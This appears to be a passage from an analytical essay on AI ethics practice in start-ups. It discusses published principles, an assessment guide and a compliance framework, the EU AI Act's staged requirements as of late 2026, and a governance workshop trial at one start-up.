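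German start-ups wanted to market themselves as responsible because clients didn't understand the technology, but those clients can't easily check whether the claim is true. Winecoff and Watkins's interviews show that founders can sincerely hold one set of standards and present another to the people who fund them. They were studying exaggerated claims about AI, though, so the interviews don't show that start-ups exaggerate their ethics.

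Those interviews, like the German ones, date from before ChatGPT. A later survey suggests that written principles have become common among start-ups. Impink (2024) invited 4,593 AI start-ups, mainly in the EU and the United States, and received 376 responses, 59% of which reported having ethical AI principles. Because only 8% responded, the true share could be quite different, especially if companies with principles were keener to answer. The figure also doesn't show whether anyone at those companies uses the principles.

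### What published principles can do

Sloane and Zakrzewski class mission statements and codes of conduct as ethics materials, so a published list of values is only one possible way to put a *principle*, in their sense, into practice. They can therefore criticise abstract norms while making principles central to their account.

The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt made the best-known criticism of published principles in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). He notes that lists of AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice). But medicine has supports that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. Their profession has long-established norms about what a good doctor does and tested ways of turning principles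 into decisions. Courts and professional bodies can punish doctors who fail in their duties. Without such supports, Mittelstadt argues, agreement on a word like "fairness" can hide deep disagreement about what it requires.

Sloane and Zakrzewski cite Mittelstadt once, for the criticism of norms and methods that "have little bearing on actual practice", to explain that their own principles are different. They agree with him that stating values doesn't by itself change what people do. But they describe existing work on norms and tools as important, and they don't claim that published principles are useless or take up the comparison with medicine.

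Sloane and Zakrzewski's findings bear on Mittelstadt's argument that AI developers lack a professional history, though they don't discuss how. They find that German start-ups draw on a long professional history, but it mainly concerns how employers and employees should treat each other. It gives engineers a voice in the company, but it doesn't give people affected by the technology, such as someone walking through an automatic door, anything like a patient's claim on a doctor.

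Published principles also have evidence in their favour. Deng and colleagues report that many practitioners in the United States and Britain first became aware of responsible AI through public discussion and their own companies' policies. In Australia, the government's AI Ethics Principles shaped how practitioners understood fairness, transparency and accountability. A 2024 study found companies turning voluntary guidelines into compulsory checklists and internal audits. A vague list of principles may therefore later become a rule with some force. It could also help the volunteers in a working group, who could quote the company's own promise to a reluctant manager.

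In *Challenges of responsible AI in practice*, Sadek, Kallina and colleagues (2025) call guidelines a step in the right direction but conclude that they currently fail to affect practice. They blame the abstract wording, the difficulty of choosing between values and measuring success, the division of AI development among many parties, and the lack of people inside companies who argue for the guidelines or answer for breaking them. None of these problems is a reason to stop writing principles, and most could be reduced by supporting them better.

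### Is there a gap to bridge?

In fieldwork with three start-ups that had AI in their portfolios, Ruster and Davis (2025) found that principles and practices were mixed together and that values shifted with time and circumstances. In *The Gaps that Never Were*, they reject the assumption, which both sides of this debate tend to make, that principles exist first and companies then fail to put them into practice. They argue that the usual talk of "bridging the gap" implies that principles and practice are separate, that people move in a straight line from one to the other, and that neither changes in the process.

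All three start-ups were reworking their principles, so they were perhaps the least likely places to find a forgotten list of values. There may be a gap between principles and practice at a company that copied its principles from a competitor and never looked at them again. The finding does fit Sloane and Zakrzewski's view of a principle as both an ideal and a set of activities. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) also endorse it and describe governance as a continuing negotiation. Jarvers was the AI governance officer of the start-up they studied, but their endorsement comes in a discussion of earlier research and is not a result of their own experiment.

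Even if there is no single gap between principles and practice, good intentions still often come to nothing. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who worked on AI against human trafficking. Nearly everyone in that field wants to prevent exploitation, but the interviewees disagreed about what this required. One helped to run a chatbot for people who might be under an abuser's control. It had no user accounts, stored no internet addresses and included a button for leaving quickly, because any trace could expose the user. A developer of investigative technology wanted as many traces as possible and held that people who exploit others "have no right to privacy". A published principle of privacy would not have settled which approach to take, much as Mittelstadt would expect.

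Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four points at which an ethical concern can disappear. People may fail to perceive it, as when a practitioner with law-enforcement experience had almost nothing to say about the risk of racial profiling. They may notice it but judge something else more important, such as revenue. They may want to act but lack the time or authority, or decide that it is someone else's job. One software engineer thought ethics was up to whoever used the technology. Finally, a concern may influence a design that the company never releases or soon abandons. These findings rely on people's own accounts of their work in a field very different from factory software, so they don't show how often each problem occurs in start-ups.

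The four points are still useful for examining the German cases. The employees in the kitchen perceived a danger in the automatic doors, judged it serious enough to raise and acted by telling their colleagues. It is unknown whether the concern influenced the product. Do-Ngoc and Carmel found that people were better able to act when they had spare time, experience of more than one professional setting and a mandate that others recognised. The strategy group had paid time, and its members probably had some breadth of experience. It also had a mandate to write a strategy, but nothing in the account suggests that it could delay a product.

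## Fitting new rules into existing practice: the assessment guide and the EU AI Act

Sloane and Zakrzewski based an assessment guide on their idea that new tools and rules "stick" better when they extend existing practice. The guide is meant for companies, regulators and researchers who have to choose a socio-technical innovation or decide where to put it. For instance, if employees already raise concerns at a weekly meeting, adding a question about bias to that meeting should be easier than setting up a separate review board. They thought the guide would be particularly useful for complying with the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose.

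### The assessment guide

The guide has two sets of questions. One maps the ethics practice a company already has, using the five elements of the anatomy. In the other, the company describes what the innovation is, how it works and what it should achieve, and then considers how it fits each element.

| Element | Existing practice | The innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | What framework for AI ethics do people already act on, and what does it mean? | How does the innovation fit this principle? |
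| Needs | What needs does the framework meet? | How does the innovation address them? |
| Narratives | What stories support the principle in this organisation? | How can the innovation become part of those stories? |
| Ethics materials | What concrete form does the principle take? | How can existing ethics materials incorporate the innovation? |
| Cultural genealogy | What cultural roots and earlier practices lie behind the principle? | How does the innovation connect to them? |

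The following start-up is fictional, since Sloane and Zakrzewski don't work through a full case. It has 20 employees and sells software that ranks job applicants. A compliance officer handles data protection, and a voluntary ethics working group meets over lunch. The AI Act will require the company to produce technical documentation, a file that describes the system and shows that it meets the Act's requirements.

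The company's existing principle is responsibility, which here means that everyone speaks up and one person keeps the records. It helps the company comply with data protection law and reassure clients who don't understand the software. Employees explain the principle by saying that clear duties keep the company honest. The ethics materials are the compliance officer's records and the working group's newsletter. The principle's historical background is the German tradition of workplace order.

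The documentation seems to fit the start-up's existing practice. Naming an author for each part of the file would be a form of responsibility, and sales staff could show clients a summary. The story about clear duties already covers the documentation. The compliance officer could extend the existing records, much as earlier companies wrote down their workplace rules, and the working group could draft the part on risks to applicants. The start-up might therefore give the job to these people instead of buying a finished file from a consultant.

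This plan is reasonable, and the questions usefully lead to particular people and documents. But almost any innovation would pass, because a manager who has to explain *how* something fits will usually find an answer. The guide also has no procedure for an innovation that doesn't fit, and a company can't ignore a legal duty because it fits badly. The answers also depend on who gives them. Those above reflect the compliance officer's work, and nobody has asked the engineers who would have to supply most of the information.

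Sloane and Zakrzewski proposed the guide without testing it, and they recommend that future research develop and test a usable version. They say it isn't a simple checklist, because they want each organisation to build a theory of its ethics from its own material. Their version of that exercise took 64 interviews. A start-up with 20 employees is more likely to spend an afternoon on it and will probably treat the table as a checklist.

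### Starting from the regulation

Sloane and Moss published *Introducing a Practice-Based Compliance Framework (PCF) for Addressing New Regulatory Challenges* in March 2022, three months before the start-up study appeared. Their framework begins with what a law requires and then turns to the company's habits. They had in mind the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Lawmakers had signalled it years in advance, but many companies waited and then had to rebuild their data management in a hurry.

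The framework has three steps. In the *regulation analysis*, a company establishes who made the rule, where it applies, which technology it covers and what it requires. The company then picks one requirement and works out what it would have to do differently. In the *social practice analysis*, it identifies the practice the requirement affects, the materials, competences and meanings that make up this practice, and its "carriers", the people who do the work. In the *synthesis*, it decides which of these elements must change, which existing processes could help and who could lead the change. It repeats the exercise for each requirement.

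Sloane and Moss illustrate this with a bill on automated hiring tools that the New York City Council passed in November 2021. The bill required a bias audit before anyone used such a tool. It also required that candidates be told that a tool was assessing them and which qualifications and characteristics it used. Sloane and Moss take the role of a company that sells hiring software and choose the duty to disclose the characteristics.

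The affected practice is designing the hiring tool. Its materials include training data, a statistical model and a web interface. Its competences are applied statistics and interface design, and its meanings include engineers' ideas of what makes a good model. Its carriers are the engineers who build the model and interface.

Knowing what to write in the interface is harder than adding a paragraph of text to it. Engineers can build a tool that predicts well without knowing which characteristics made it accurate, so they need to learn how to find out. Sloane and Moss suggest extending the tests that engineers already run on their models to measure how much each characteristic matters. Machine learning engineers could lead the work, especially if the company presents it as an exciting research problem. Project managers would have to give them time, and interface designers would have to leave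 room for the text.

The framework is easier to use than the assessment guide because the law sets the goal. It also keeps competences, which have no clear place in the anatomy, and in this example skill is the main obstacle. A start-up that used only the guide could find a good place for the disclosure and still not know how to write it. But Sloane and Moss's example is also hypothetical. They chose a duty that engineers might enjoy. The bias audit would have been a harder test because it could embarrass the company.

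### What the AI Act requires in December 2026

The EU AI Act defines the risk categories, and the provider classifies its system first. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, can check the classification later, so a start-up can't wait for them to tell it which rules apply. Sloane and Zakrzewski misdescribed this important feature of the 2021 proposal when they wrote that the authorities "must individually assess the risk tier of an AI application". A provider may decide that its system poses no significant risk even though it belongs to a listed high-risk area. It must then document this assessment before selling the system and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the assessment.

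The Act took effect in August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the most demanding ones because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

- 2 February 2025: bans on certain uses of AI, and general provisions that include a duty concerning staff's knowledge of AI
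- 2 August 2025: rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models
- 2 August 2026: most other rules, including transparency
- 2 December 2026: new bans on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, and a duty to mark AI-generated content for systems already on the market before August 2026
- 2 December 2027: rules for high-risk systems in listed areas
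- 2 August 2028: rules for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law

The listed areas include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The fictional hiring start-up would therefore have another year to prepare its technical documentation. It might have longer, because a model lawfully on the market before the deadline does not have to meet the new requirements until its design changes significantly. This gives start-ups a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

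The law firm Cobalt points out that the postponement did not cover the transparency duties. A start-up with a chatbot must already make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It must also take steps to support its staff's knowledge of AI, although the 2026 amendment made clear that the start-up need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

The EU AI Act lets small companies provide their technical documentation on a simplified form, which the European Commission must supply and the bodies that certify products must accept. All small and medium-sized companies can now also set up a quality management system in a simpler way, an option previously limited to the very smallest. The system may be proportionate to the company's size, but it must still meet the rigour and level of protection that the Act requires.

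The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, the European Parliament reports, and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules, so without the standards start-ups are less sure how to comply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment was more cosmetic than real and mainly gave Brussels more time.

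Start-ups without a lawyer may turn to free online compliance checkers. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of them. They ran six scenarios, including CV-screening software, through the eight checkers that used questionnaires, and collected 48 reports. They concluded that the checkers were useful only for early orientation. The reports often repeated the law without setting out who should do what, and might lead a small company to believe wrongly that it complied.

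The German digital ministry's 2025 draft law to implement the EU AI Act would give most of the supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates energy and telecommunications networks. Other authorities would continue to oversee the fields they already supervise, such as finance.

Much of what German start-ups told Sloane and Zakrzewski about ethics falls outside this law. The Act doesn't apply to systems for exclusively military purposes, and it doesn't specify which customers companies should refuse. Software that only optimises performance or controls quality isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or their health. The computer-vision company with the ethics matrix may well have had no high-risk product for this reason. Its employees' procedure for judging clients would be of little help in documenting a model.

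### A trial in one start-up

Jarvers, the governance officer, worked at a start-up that makes AI software for training and supporting industrial workers. It had about ten people in development and related roles. None of its products was high-risk, but management wanted to prepare for the Act. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos extracted 14 requirements from the legal text and took them to a 90-minute workshop in November 2025. They cite the 2022 claim about which practices last, and they applied it by holding the workshop during a strategy meeting the company had already planned.

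The eight participants were three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner, who sets priorities for what the team builds. In small groups, they noted what the company already did about each requirement and suggested what else it could do. Everyone then placed the suggestions on a chart of impact against effort.

Some requirements matched what developers wanted anyway. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, and the team had been planning better logs to find out why its AI made mistakes. The company already met other requirements, such as telling users that they were dealing with AI. Technical documentation, formal risk management and data governance (rules for the quality and handling of data) ended up in the corner of the chart labelled "Money Pit", for high effort and low impact. Developers saw documentation and formal risk management as paperwork for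 auditors. They were also unsure what data governance the law required of a company that used other firms' models instead of training its own.

After the workshop, seven of the eight agreed that governance requirements competed with product quality for time and resources. When asked how the company should introduce new requirements, four wanted developers and the governance officer to decide on them and carry them out together, two wanted developers involved in carrying them out, and nobody wanted only to receive information. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos report few other survey figures, so the evidence that attitudes improved comes mostly from comments, such as one participant's remark that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil".

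They followed three measures for eight weeks:

- **Logging:** Two developers spent about 32 working hours in total installing a logging system. When they ran into trouble on the first day, the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a customer delivery was due. They finished in time, and the system soon helped them trace errors that customers reported. It met the legal requirement only in part, since it recorded which organisation had used the AI but not which person, as the Act requires for certain high-risk systems.
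- **Telling users about AI:** A two-hour check found that the chatbot's name, icon and opening message already told users enough. The company only had to write this down.
- **Technical documentation:** The governance officer interviewed three developers and drew diagrams of the system with them, which took about eight hours. This covered part of what the law demands. The developers considered its value beyond compliance "negligible" and worried about keeping it up to date. The Commission still hadn't published the simplified form, so the company also risked doing the work twice.

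The logging system supports the idea that people adopt new rules more easily when the rules meet an existing need. But even this popular measure was nearly set aside to meet a delivery date, and eight weeks is too short to show whether any of the changes will last. The workshop also didn't test the assessment guide, because participants didn't map principles, narratives or cultural genealogy. Nor was there a similar company that introduced the same requirements without a workshop, for comparison.

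The company was unusually favourable for such a trial because its managers were supportive and it already had certificates for information security and AI management. Jarvers designed and led the workshop and had a professional interest in its success, and participants put their names on the surveys. An outside co-facilitator and Papakyriakopoulos, who had no connection with the company, provided some check on bias, but they couldn't remove colleagues' reluctance to criticise the workshop to Jarvers.

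The documentation result is a problem for the assessment guide. In the fictional hiring company, technical documentation fitted all five elements, but the guide's answers were given from the compliance officer's point of view. Real developers thought such documentation was nearly worthless to them. A company has several practices at once, so a measure that continues the compliance officer's work may interrupt the engineers' work.

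### What fits and what protects

A measure can suit a company's habits but do little for the people its product affects. Job applicants would benefit from an independent audit that could stop the sale of a biased hiring tool, but few start-ups have anything like it to build on, and another lunchtime discussion would fit much better. At the start-up with the ethics matrix, one more survey would also have fit better than a binding employee veto, because the founders were used to making the final decision. A company that chooses measures by fit could keep adding them without limiting what its founders can do.

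Sloane and Zakrzewski anticipate part of this objection. They say their approach is no "silver bullet" and want it to complement work on inequality and intersectionality (how disadvantages such as racism and sexism combine). They add that studying practices instead of individuals doesn't excuse powerful people for union busting, tax evasion or harassment. They also recommend that researchers further develop the theory's treatment of power and justice. These are fair points about the theory, but they didn't change the guide, which has no questions about who gains, who could be harmed or who can say no.

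Sloane and Moss state the objection more bluntly. They concede that critics could call their framework too focused on compliance, and say it leaves larger issues of "power, oppression, and capital" untouched. They answer that the framework can reduce the polarisation between technologists and social scientists and between regulators and industry, and so move the industry slowly towards accountability and equity. This may be a benefit, but it doesn't answer the objection, because engineers and regulators could get on well and still agree on measures that do little for job applicants.

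Sloane and Zakrzewski's framework contains a better answer than the one they give. It starts from a legal requirement, so existing practice affects only how a company complies, not whether it does. The developers in the workshop would probably have dropped formal risk management if they had been free to. Under a binding rule, they could still choose who does it, when and with which tools, and knowledge of a company's routines is most useful for those decisions.

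This protection applies only where the law does. No legal duty for high-risk systems yet applied to the workshop company's products, and founders are largely free to choose their clients. In such cases, a start-up that relies on the assessment guide is guided only by its own habits, unless it adds a question about the people outside the company.

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos accept that outsiders need evidence to check companies that act in their own interest. A requirement can therefore be worth having even if developers think it is box-ticking, because it benefits an inspector or a rejected applicant. The developers' attitude still matters, since an inspector depends on what they write. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos suggest presenting documentation as a way for a team to understand and improve its own system. That might improve the documentation, but the developers who made the diagrams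 had already considered such benefits and didn't think they were worth the effort.
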